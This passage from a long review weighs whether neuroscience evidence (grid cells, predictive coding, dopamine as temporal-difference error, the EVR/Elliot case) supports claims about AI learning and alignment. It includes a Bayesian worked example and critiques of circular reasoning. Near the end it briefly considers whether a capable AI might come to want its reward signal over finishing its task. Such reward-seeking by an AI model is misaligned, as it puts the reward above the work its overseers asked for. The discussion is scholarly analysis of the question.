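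The newest comparisons examine the order of processing as well as the overall match. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* (2025) used each of the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2 to predict electrical activity at different moments around each word. In Broca's area, a language region near the front of the brain, the order of the layers corresponded to the order of activity over time. The same was true of Llama 2, a later model from Meta. This is a more specific resemblance than a high score, since a network could contain all the right features but build them in a different order. But any system that starts with single words and gradually adds context might show it, so the result fits Antonello and Huth's explanation as well as the predictive one. *Brain-AI convergence*, a review from June 2026, nevertheless describes the brain's language pathway as a case of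 predictive coding.

### Grid cells and 11,000 networks

A similar argument about navigation led to a much longer dispute. Grid cells, discovered in rats in 2005, fire when the animal is at any point of a triangular lattice across the floor. They lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, whose place cells fire at only one or a few spots. Grid cells seem to help with path integration, which is keeping track of your position from your own speed and direction, as you might when crossing a dark room. Mice whose grid cells no longer fire normally become worse at it.

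In 2018 two teams trained networks to do path integration and found units that fired in grid-like patterns. One of the teams, at DeepMind, wrote in *Nature* that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". If so, brains and networks had developed the same solution independently, and the task alone was enough to explain the grid-like firing seen in the brain.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), tested this by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs and settings. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those showed grid-like activity. Even that 10 per cent overstates how common such activity is, because a network counted if a single unit showed it, and the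 team had mostly used settings close to those that had worked before.

The result depended mainly on how researchers asked the network to report its position. Networks that gave map coordinates, or a distance and an angle, learned to navigate without grids. So did networks that reported position through artificial place cells, each with a simple bump of activity around one spot. Grids appeared when the researchers surrounded each bump with a ring of suppressed activity:

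target = narrow bump − wider, shallower bump

A simple bump does not favour any particular spacing. Subtracting the wider bump removes the broadest variations across the room and leaves variations of a particular width, so the target already favours patterns with a certain distance between peaks. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the width of the bumps, the spacing of the grids changed too. Real place cells lack the ring that the subtraction creates around each bump. The areas where they fire also vary in size, and many cells fire in several places. Networks trained on targets with this variety still navigated well but did not develop grids.

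On the other side, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues had developed a mathematical account of how the shape of the target produces grids. *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023) argued that networks trained on path integration develop hexagonal grids if their units cannot have negative activity, and that these networks fit recordings better than hand-designed models do. In a separate reply, the researchers took the criticism to be about undisclosed fine-tuning and said their theory already accounted for the new results. They also released code in which simple bumps produced a lattice, though it was square rather than hexagonal.

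Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that all networks need some tuning, but that their objection was to choosing an unrealistic target and then crediting path integration with the result. The new code used a different design that randomly switched off half of certain units during training. When fewer units were switched off, the lattices disappeared but the network could still navigate. The reply had also reported that grids survive changes in bump width, but only for widths between 11 and 13 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues tried widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that small changes could remove the grids.

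Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, partly agree with both sides. They do not think the need for special settings is fatal, because the brain might use those settings. They consider the unrealistic place cells a more serious problem. They also find that path integration helps explain how the lattices are arranged. Without it, the special targets produce lattices at two angles, 30 degrees apart. In an animal, the cells in one group, or module, have lattices at the same angle that are shifted copies of each other, and networks develop this arrangement when they also have to do path integration. The arrangement makes the task easier because, if one cell in a module is active and the animal takes a step north, the next cell to fire is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever the animal is in the room.

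Other differences remain. An animal's grid cells form several modules with different spacings, and Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models of this kind that produce such modules without researchers building them in. In some networks, cells that fire in stripes track position, and the network can manage without its grid cells. The brain seems to work differently, since recordings support an older, hand-designed model in which cells that respond to both position and direction shift activity from one grid cell to the next.

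Results from the same networks also cast doubt on the regression method. A 2021 study reported that the networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex nearly as well as recordings from other mice did, although Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid cells in them. Schaeffer's group suspected that some networks scored well because their activity was more varied, which gives a regression more patterns to combine. Two other groups found a similar relationship between varied activity and high scores in studies of vision and hearing. For language, Schrimpf and colleagues had partly tested this explanation by giving each word as many random numbers as GPT-2 has units in a layer. These scored below 15 per cent, so the quantity of numbers alone does not explain the match, though the variety of useful features still might.

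### Alexander on people as predictors

Scott Alexander used the idea that people are predictors to defend AI against a common dismissal. People who doubt that language models think often say that they are "just" next-token predictors, a token being a word or part of one. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which he published on his blog in February 2026, replies that this confuses several levels of explanation:

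| Level | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favours survival and reproduction | Companies, which seek profit |
| How it learns | By predicting what it will sense next | By predicting the next token |
| What it learns | A model of the world and ordinary ways of thinking | The same |
| How it carries this out | Strange patterns of neural activity | Strange patterns of network activity |

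Alexander argues that a model trained to predict tokens need not solve a sum by working out which token usually comes next, just as a person whose brain evolution shaped for reproduction carries the one without thinking about having children. Researchers at Anthropic examined how Claude decides where to break a line of text, a task that is itself token prediction. They found that Claude keeps count of the characters with a spiral-shaped pattern in six dimensions and compares this count with others by rotating the pattern.

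Alexander gives much less evidence that people learn by prediction. He says that neuroscientists increasingly regard predictive coding as a key principle of the brain, and quotes Wikipedia's description of the theory, which gives no evidence for it. He could have cited the podcast experiment, but that would show at most that people predict words. His table of levels depends on the stronger claim that prediction is the main way the brain *learns*, and Antonello and Huth say the language studies cannot support that claim.

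Alexander's example of a strange pattern in the brain is also disputed. He mentions cells in the entorhinal cortex (grid cells) whose combined activity has the shape of a doughnut, and says that learning by prediction discovers this sort of trick. The hand-designed models had already produced the doughnut from the connections between the cells, without any learning by prediction. Alexander may still be right, because path integration involves predicting where you will be after the next step, but researchers have argued since 2018 about whether training on that task is enough to produce grids.

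His reply to the word "just" doesn't depend on the neuroscience. The comparison with evolution is enough to show that a system need not think about the goal it was trained on, and the Claude experiment shows what one model does instead. Without the neuroscience, though, he can't support the claim that people and language models are predictors at the *same* level. A critic could then accept that models do more than guess words and still hold that people learn in an importantly different way.

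### Sutskever and the man without emotions

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start Safe Superintelligence, used a medical case to ask what AI systems might lack. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 podcast interview, he recalled reading about a man who stopped feeling emotions after a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

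His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that the man had lost something like a value function, an estimate of how much future reward to expect from a situation. Sutskever agreed that the machine-learning counterpart of emotion should be "some kind of a value function thing", but doubted that the analogy was a great one, because value functions were not then prominent in how companies trained their models. He also proposed that evolution had hardwired how emotions influence people's value function.

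Sutskever didn't name the patient. The story closely resembles the case of a man known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985. Surgeons had removed a tumour from EVR, along with part of the lower middle region of his frontal lobes. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he lost his job, went bankrupt and could spend hours choosing a restaurant by comparing menus and seating plans. Damasio's 1994 book *Descartes' Error* made a very similar patient famous as Elliot, and many writers take the two to be the same man.

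Damasio's explanation was close to Sutskever's. He argued that emotions, felt partly through the body, mark some options as good or bad before we reason about them. In 1994 he and his colleagues tested patients with similar injuries on a card game. Two of the four decks paid $100 a card but lost money overall because of occasional large penalties, and the other two paid $50 a card and made a profit. Healthy players gradually moved to the profitable decks, while the patients kept choosing the losing ones.

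But the injury may have damaged more than emotion. In the standard game, the losing decks pay well for the first few cards, so a player has to give up an early preference. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards in 2005 so that the penalties came sooner, and patients with damage to this region then played about as well as healthy people. They may therefore have struggled with the original game because they had trouble changing their minds once a good option turned bad. Removing a piece of cortex also cuts the connections that run through it, so one patient cannot show which of several lost abilities caused the trouble.

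The comparison with a value function also doesn't fully explain the man's hours of indecision. An agent that values every pair of socks equally has no reason to prefer one, but it can quickly pick one at random. The explanation therefore needs a further assumption, that the man kept deliberating until one option seemed clearly better. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, an online commentary, reads the case the other way, as a sign of how robust evolution's design is, since "in many ways things remained fine". Another commentary, *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, compares this kind of reasoning to what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called greedy reductionism, the rush to explain something complicated with too simple a theory.

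Sutskever's practical point about training does not depend on the medical case. A model may take thousands of steps to solve a problem and receive a score only at the end. A value function could let it learn along the way, as TD learning does, though Sutskever thought that a model could learn all the same things without one, "just more slowly". The medical case matters only to his larger suggestion that people make good decisions because evolution gave them simple, hardwired emotions, which an AI might not acquire from text. To support that suggestion, researchers would need patients who had lost their emotions and little else.

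## Is the reasoning circular?

People who call an argument from brains to AI circular may mean any of four faults, and correcting one doesn't necessarily correct the others.

The simplest kind of circular reasoning is assuming the conclusion. For example, Pope and Turner wrote that if predictive processing is right, brains obviously do self-supervised learning. Predictive processing already includes that claim, so the argument is valid but gives a doubter no reason to change their mind.

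Counting one source twice is harder to spot, because each piece of evidence may be sound on its own. Byrnes and shard theory both hold that the cortex starts out knowing almost nothing, but Pope and Turner, who proposed shard theory, relied on Byrnes for most of their case, so the agreement adds little. Checking whether two sources are independent means tracing where their ideas came from, and the result can support the theory. For example, the reader who suspected that a description of the lamprey's brain came from reinforcement learning was probably wrong.

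Researchers may also test models from only one family. If a team fits four versions of reinforcement learning to an animal's choices and one fits well, the team learns which version to prefer, but not whether a different kind of model would fit better. Gigerenzer and Sturm warned that the tool behind a theory can also determine which data researchers collect, and that those data may be useless for testing a rival theory. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor, Schütt and colleagues, 2023) describes these networks as a language for expressing many hypotheses about the brain. A high score for one network is therefore weak support for neural networks in general, just as one successful Bayesian model is weak support for the Bayesian brain hypothesis.

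The last fault is the extrapolator's circle, which the philosopher Daniel Steel described in a 2008 book, *Across the Boundaries*. Scientists study rats to learn about people because they can't do the same experiments on people. The results carry over only if rats resemble people in the ways that matter, but someone who already knew that would have little reason to study rats. Arguments about alignment use the brain in the same way, to learn about AI systems that often haven't been built yet.

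### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much these faults can matter. All the figures in this example are invented for illustration. Start with even odds that the brain runs reinforcement learning (RL), and suppose that researchers would report a good fit with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.3 if it doesn't. After one such report:

P(brain runs RL | good fit) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

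Now suppose the researchers can adjust so many settings that they would get a good fit 75 per cent of the time even if the brain worked in some other way. The same report then raises the probability from 50 per cent to only 55. The two reports might look identical, so a reader needs to know how much freedom the researchers had to adjust the settings.

A second good report raises the probability from 75 to 90 per cent if it is independent of the first and just as informative, but leaves it at 75 per cent if it only repeats the first. Many real cases lie between these two. If there is an even chance that the second report is a repeat, the probability rises to about 81 per cent.

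Drawing conclusions about AI from brains weakens the evidence further. Suppose the probability that an AI system will have some trait, such as wanting reward for its own sake, is 60 per cent if brains run RL and 30 per cent if they don't. Before any report, the two cases are equally likely, so the probability of the trait is 45 per cent.

| Evidence about the brain | Brain runs RL | AI has the trait |
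|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 45% |
| One good report, flexible fitting | 55% | 46% |
| One good report | 75% | 52.5% |
| Two reports, the second a repeat | 75% | 52.5% |
| Two independent reports | 90% | 57% |
| Complete certainty | 100% | 60% |

Even complete certainty about the brain would leave a 40 per cent chance that the AI lacks the trait. Someone who assumes the conclusion starts at the last row, and no report can change their view.

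The extrapolator's circle affects the figures 0.6 and 0.3, which describe how closely the AI's traits depend on what is true of brains. Nobody has measured that dependence. Someone who thought it was strong might choose 0.9 and 0.1, and one good report would then raise the probability of the trait from 50 to 70 per cent. Someone who thought brains were irrelevant would use the same figure for both, so no experiment on brains could change their estimate.

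### What a good fit can show

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine how researchers reason when a network's activity matches a brain's. They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. If a model correlates with data from people's brains or behaviour, then it does what people do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. Therefore it does what people do.

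They think the first step reverses a valid inference. A model that works as people do should match the data, but so could a model that works differently. Inferring from the match that the model works as people do is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but so can a burst pipe, so a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained.

Guest and Martin's main illustration is a pair of clocks that look the same from outside and both show the right time. One runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip, so you can't learn how one works by opening the other. Philosophers use the term multiple realizability for the idea that very different mechanisms can do the same job. A correlation can be even less meaningful. Guest and Martin cite a 2021 paper, written as a warning, that found neurons in the mouse brain whose activity correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency.

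They also point out that researchers seldom apply the first step when a model fails. Slight changes to a photograph of a panda can make a network label it a gibbon, even though people still see a panda. If a match shows that a network works as people do, such a mismatch should count against it. Researchers usually conclude instead that the network needs different training or an extra mechanism. This is often a sensible way to improve a model. But if successes count in favour of a type of model and failures only lead to repairs, a good fit was likely whether or not the brain works that way, as in the flexible fitting example.

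The charge of fallacy is too strong if it means that a good fit is worthless. Affirming the consequent is an error in deduction, and most arguments in science are not deductions. In the worked example, a good fit rightly raised the probability that the brain ran RL from 50 per cent to 75, because the fit was three times as likely if the brain ran RL as if it did not. Guest and Martin note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy. They add that it works only when researchers have several good explanations to choose from, and they doubt that brain research has reached that point.

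In the clock example, a clockwork clock and one that needs no winding would both show the right time, so seeing the right time doesn't tell you which kind you have. But if nobody winds the clock for a month and it stops, that is good evidence of clockwork. Similarly, the experiments that separated TD learning from the retrospective model of dopamine tested cases where the two predict different results. Another recording of a dopamine burst after unexpected juice would not have helped, because both predict it.

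Guest and Martin accept some analogies. Following the philosopher John Norton, they say that facts about the particular subject decide whether an analogy is justified. If you measure the melting point of one sample of a chemical element, you can apply the result to every other sample, because elements are uniform. You can't do this with wax, because "wax" is a name for many different mixtures. AI systems are more like wax, since they differ in design, in training data and in whether their training used rewards.

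*Modern Alchemy* (Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij, 2025) extends the criticism to the popular idea of reverse engineering the brain. European alchemists and manufacturers spent generations trying to reproduce Chinese porcelain. In 1794 Josiah Spode made a new type, bone china, with ash from cattle bones. It was white, thin and translucent enough to be a good substitute, but it would be a mistake to infer that Chinese potters had used bones. Guest and colleagues contrast this with the copying of IBM's System/360 computers in the Soviet bloc. They argue that researchers who believe the mind is a kind of computer often judge their models by how closely the properties match, as if they were copying a substance. One of their examples is Schrimpf and colleagues' hope that language models could help reverse-engineer the brain.

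This objection applies mainly to people who hold that the mind is a computer. They can answer it by saying which computation they think the brain performs and designing an experiment in which a different computation would give a different result. Dabney and colleagues did something close to this with their three predictions about dopamine neurons.

Another dispute is whether a network's internal structure can teach us about anything outside the network. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) sets out the sceptical case, including the worry that some connection strengths may mean nothing by themselves. In 2023 the philosopher Emily Sullivan had already replied to such doubts, arguing that networks can represent their targets in the way highly simplified toy models do. If Sullivan is right, a network could teach us something about the brain without resembling it part by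 part, but researchers would have to say which of the network's features are simplifications.

### Brain scans and the wrong learning rate

Most evidence about reward learning in people comes from functional MRI (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen, not the firing of individual neurons. Researchers run a learning model on the rewards each person received and obtain a prediction error for every trial. They look for parts of the brain whose activity rises and falls with those errors. Running the model requires choosing a learning rate. Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, asked what happens if the learning rate is wrong.

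The answer is that very little happens. Suppose the average reward stays the same throughout a long experiment. If the person's true learning rate is a and the researchers assume b, the correlation between the true prediction errors and the assumed ones is:

correlation = (a + b) × √((2 − a)(2 − b)) / (2(a + b − ab))

If someone learns slowly, at a rate of 0.1, and the researchers assume 0.9, the correlation is still 0.79. In the worst case it is about 0.7, so the analysis would usually still find the signal.

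Both calculations use the same rewards. When the learning rate is close to 0, the prediction hardly changes, so the error is roughly the reward minus a constant. A part of the brain that responds to reward will therefore look much like a part that signals errors in predicting reward. The dopamine recordings of the 1990s had persuaded people because they separated the two.

Wilson and Niv confirmed this with data from an earlier experiment, in which 16 people chose between pictures that paid different amounts of money, including one that paid either nothing or 40 cents at random. They analysed activity in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives a lot of dopamine, using learning rates from 0.01 to 1. For most people, the difference in fit between the best and worst rates was in a range statisticians call "barely worth mentioning".

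The learning rate made more difference in a second experiment, where 16 people chose among four options whose average payments drifted over time. The data suggested an average learning rate of 0.36, though Wilson and Niv advise caution about this figure. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which lies low at the front of the brain, matched prediction errors when they assumed a low learning rate and the values of the options when they assumed a high one. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about what the region does by changing one number in their model.

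Wilson and Niv conclude that researchers who want to know *where* the brain processes rewards needn't worry much about the exact learning rate, but those who want to know *what* a region computes need a more careful design. They can let the rewards drift, run more trials, or check separately that activity rises with the reward and falls with the prediction. People's choices can also help narrow down the rate. The study covers only the learning rate in simple RL models, and Wilson and Niv left to future work the question of how well fMRI can distinguish between different kinds of model. But if fMRI can barely distinguish a learning rate of 0.1 from one of 0.9, a good fit to a scan is weak evidence for a particular algorithm.

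Recordings of dopamine itself can test more specific predictions. If the time between a signal and a reward is divided into many short steps, TD learning predicts that the error will move gradually from the reward back to the signal, through the moments in between. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues found this gradual shift, which they called "a long-sought link" between dopamine and the TD algorithm. A plain reward signal would not produce it. But the same year, Jeong and colleagues published results that contradicted the predictions of standard TD learning, so the question remained open.

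Supporters of TD learning have also extended the theory. Starkweather and Uchida (2021), in *Dopamine signals as temporal difference errors*, describe evidence that when an animal can't be sure what situation it is in, its dopamine neurons calculate errors from the probabilities of the possible situations. Such an extension strengthens the theory if it predicts new results, but if researchers add it only to explain results they already have, it makes a good fit more likely whatever the brain is doing.

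### From rats to people, and from brains to AI

*Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, uses aflatoxins, poisons produced by moulds, to illustrate the problem. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but experiments on mice found no such effect. People exposed to aflatoxins get cancer more often, but something else might explain that, and deliberately exposing people to find out would be unethical. Scientists therefore needed to know whether people are more like rats or mice.

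One approach is to assume that a result carries over unless there is some reason to think otherwise. Steel calls this simple induction. Oddly, the less anyone knows about two species, the easier it then is to justify extrapolating from one to the other. Simple induction also gives no guidance when the evidence conflicts, as it did with the rats and mice.

Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes for research on animals. Scientists can compare only the stages where a difference is most likely and would matter most, so they don't have to know the whole process in people. For aflatoxins, they compared how mice, rats and people break down the poison. The first stage was similar in all three, but in the second only mice made the poison harmless very effectively. The poison also produced the same kind of mutation in rats and in human cells grown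 in the laboratory. Scientists could therefore conclude, without giving people the poison, that the rat was the better model.

Trott concludes from the book that many extrapolations in biology and social science are probably premature. Trott also observes that cognitive scientists often discuss using language models as "model organisms" for human thought, but say much less about which conclusions this would justify. Alignment researchers who use evidence about people to draw conclusions about AI face the same question.

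According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms*, the philosophers Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli think a model organism should represent a wide range of other species, and it should be clear what it stands for. Biologists can often appeal to common ancestry to justify generalizing from one species to another. Rats and people, for example, inherited much of their chemistry from the same ancestors. Brains and AI systems have no common ancestor. If an engineer copied a method from psychology into a program, the resemblance is certain, but the engineer can then read the program directly. If a resemblance developed during training, someone has to look for it in the trained network.

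Using brains as models of AI is also odd because scientists usually turn to a model when they can't experiment on the target. Researchers can copy a neural network, retrain it on different data, or change a single value inside it, but they can't do any of this with a human brain. The brain is therefore usually harder to study than an AI system that already exists.

The argument from brains is therefore most useful for systems that don't exist yet. Byrnes expects future AI to be much more like the brain than language models are, which would make the brain the better guide. Someone who expects future AI to develop from today's language models should study those models instead. Choosing between the two requires already knowing something about how future AI will work, which is the extrapolator's circle again.

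Comparative process tracing can still help with the systems we have. The last stage in shard theory, in which values compete to decide what the agent does, looks similar in people and in at least one network, the maze-solver. The earlier stages differ more. Burke's mice learned more from each reward when rewards were rarer, which ordinary RL programs don't do, and Claude acquired some of its good behaviour through prediction, without rewards. This is a reason to trust shard theory's account of how values compete more than its account of how an AI acquires them.

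### The case for convergence

Defenders of the brain evidence have a good reply, which does not require brains and AI systems to be alike in detail. Evolution and engineers both had to solve the problem of learning to act well in a complicated world. Evolution kept the animals that survived, and engineers keep the programs that do well on tests. If they still arrived at the same method using very different materials, the most likely explanation is that the method suits the problem. The people who build future AI will face the same problem, so they will probably arrive at that method too.

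Biologists reason in a similar way about eyes. Octopuses and people both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a layer of light-sensitive cells. Their last common ancestor had no such eye, which suggests that this is a good way to build an eye rather than an accident of one lineage's history.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the engineers found their method independently of evolution. Suppose there are ten workable methods. If all are equally good, the chance that evolution and the engineers independently arrived at the same one is 1 in 10. If one is clearly the best, assume that both were certain to find it. Someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing a match, be about 91 per cent sure that one method is best. But if the engineers copied their method from animals, a match was certain either way, and the probability stays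 at 50 per cent.

TD learning does badly on this test, because it came partly from animal psychology. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* describes a tight link between theory and experiment throughout the field. *Dopamine and temporal difference learning* (Dabney and Kurth-Nelson, 2020), DeepMind's own account of its distributional RL work, traces the study of how animals learn to predict rewards back more than a century to Pavlov.

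However, TD learning also has roots in game-playing programs. Samuel's draughts program of the 1950s corrected its assessment of a position by comparing it with assessments of later positions. Sutton and Barto write that he made no reference to animal learning, and that the idea apparently came from Claude Shannon's work on computer chess. TD learning's success at backgammon also gave engineers a reason to keep using it, wherever the idea had come from. Finding that a method copied from animals works in machines is a separate test of the method, although it is not an independent discovery of it.

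The charge of circularity is weaker against distributional RL, because AI researchers developed it before anyone looked for it in the brain. But only its use of a range of predictions was new. Comparing each reward with a prediction came from TD learning, and so partly from psychology. A defender can therefore claim that brains evolved to predict a range of outcomes and that engineers separately found this useful, but can't claim that engineers came up with reward prediction errors separately.

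Selection could also produce a misleading match. AI researchers invent many algorithms, and failed searches for them in the brain are less likely to be published than successful ones. If five wrong algorithms each have a 30 per cent chance of matching by luck, the chance that at least one will match is 83 per cent. Dabney and colleagues reduced this risk by testing three connected predictions, and Muller and colleagues later found the same patterns in monkeys. The dispute over grid cells shows a different danger, that researchers may build the match into a network through the target they train it on.

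Van Bree (2024), in *When neural network representations converge*, discusses the finding that trained networks tend to develop internal representations similar to one another's. This supports the idea that a task can strongly limit the ways of solving it. But it also means that a match between a network and a brain may be weak evidence about the design of either, since a network with a different design might have matched the brain just as well.

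Even a perfect case of convergence would be limited evidence about AI agents, for two reasons. First, an animal has to learn from rare rewards before it starves, whereas a language model first learns from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the best learning method for one may not be the best for the other. Second, a learning method does not determine a goal. Two TD learners with different rewards will learn to pursue different things. If alignment researchers discovered that brains and AI systems both use TD learning, they would learn something about *how* an AI comes to have preferences but very little about which preferences it will have.

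### The same questions for each theory

The table covers five questions about each of the main cases. The fifth column shows whether the claim about AI depends on the brain evidence at all.

| Case | Where the mathematics came from | Data that stand without it | Rivals tested | Would a different brain result change the claim about AI? | AI systems tested directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine as a TD error | Animal psychology and AI | Conditioning; the timing of dopamine bursts | Yes, especially the retrospective model | Yes, if the claim is that AI will form preferences as people do | Yes, but mostly for performance, not preferences |
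| Distributional RL | AI, building on TD learning | Differences between dopamine neurons | Mostly other RL models | No, it already worked in programs | Yes, on Atari games |
| The brain as a predictor | Data compression, statistics and AI | Ambiguous images; responses to odd tones and words | Yes, including adaptation and generally useful features | Only for claims that people and language models learn alike | Yes, language models learn by prediction |
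| Inferring goals from behaviour | Economics, psychology and AI planning | Infants' expectations about efficient movement | A rule of thumb and versions of one model | Partly, because an AI needs to know how people err | Yes, mostly in simulations and reward models |
| A second learner in the prefrontal cortex | AI | Harlow's monkeys; neurons that track choices and rewards | A few, including hidden-state inference | No, the simulated network is itself an AI system | Yes for learning, but not for goals of its own |
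| Shard theory | RL and self-supervised learning | Conditioning; learned fears; twin studies | Few | Yes, where the argument starts from people | Yes, in a maze-solver and, less directly, in Claude |
| Active inference | Statistics, physics and AI | Little that other theories can't also explain | Some, mostly in simulations | Not for the general principle | Very little |

A "yes" in the fifth column means that a claim is more vulnerable, but also that the brain evidence contributes something to it. For example, the argument in *Human preferences as RL critic values* would be weaker if the retrospective model of dopamine were correct. By contrast, the worry that training can produce a second learner should be just as strong if Wang and colleagues turn out to be wrong about the prefrontal cortex, so the brain evidence cannot be an important reason for it.

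The last column needs careful reading because a test of an AI system may not test the claim that matters for alignment. Programs with a critic have played games very well, but that does not show whether a capable AI would come to want its reward signal. Turner's proposed experiment, in which a trained system must choose between getting the reward and finishing the task, would test that directly. Its result would count for or against shard theory's claim about AI whichever theory of dopamine is correct.
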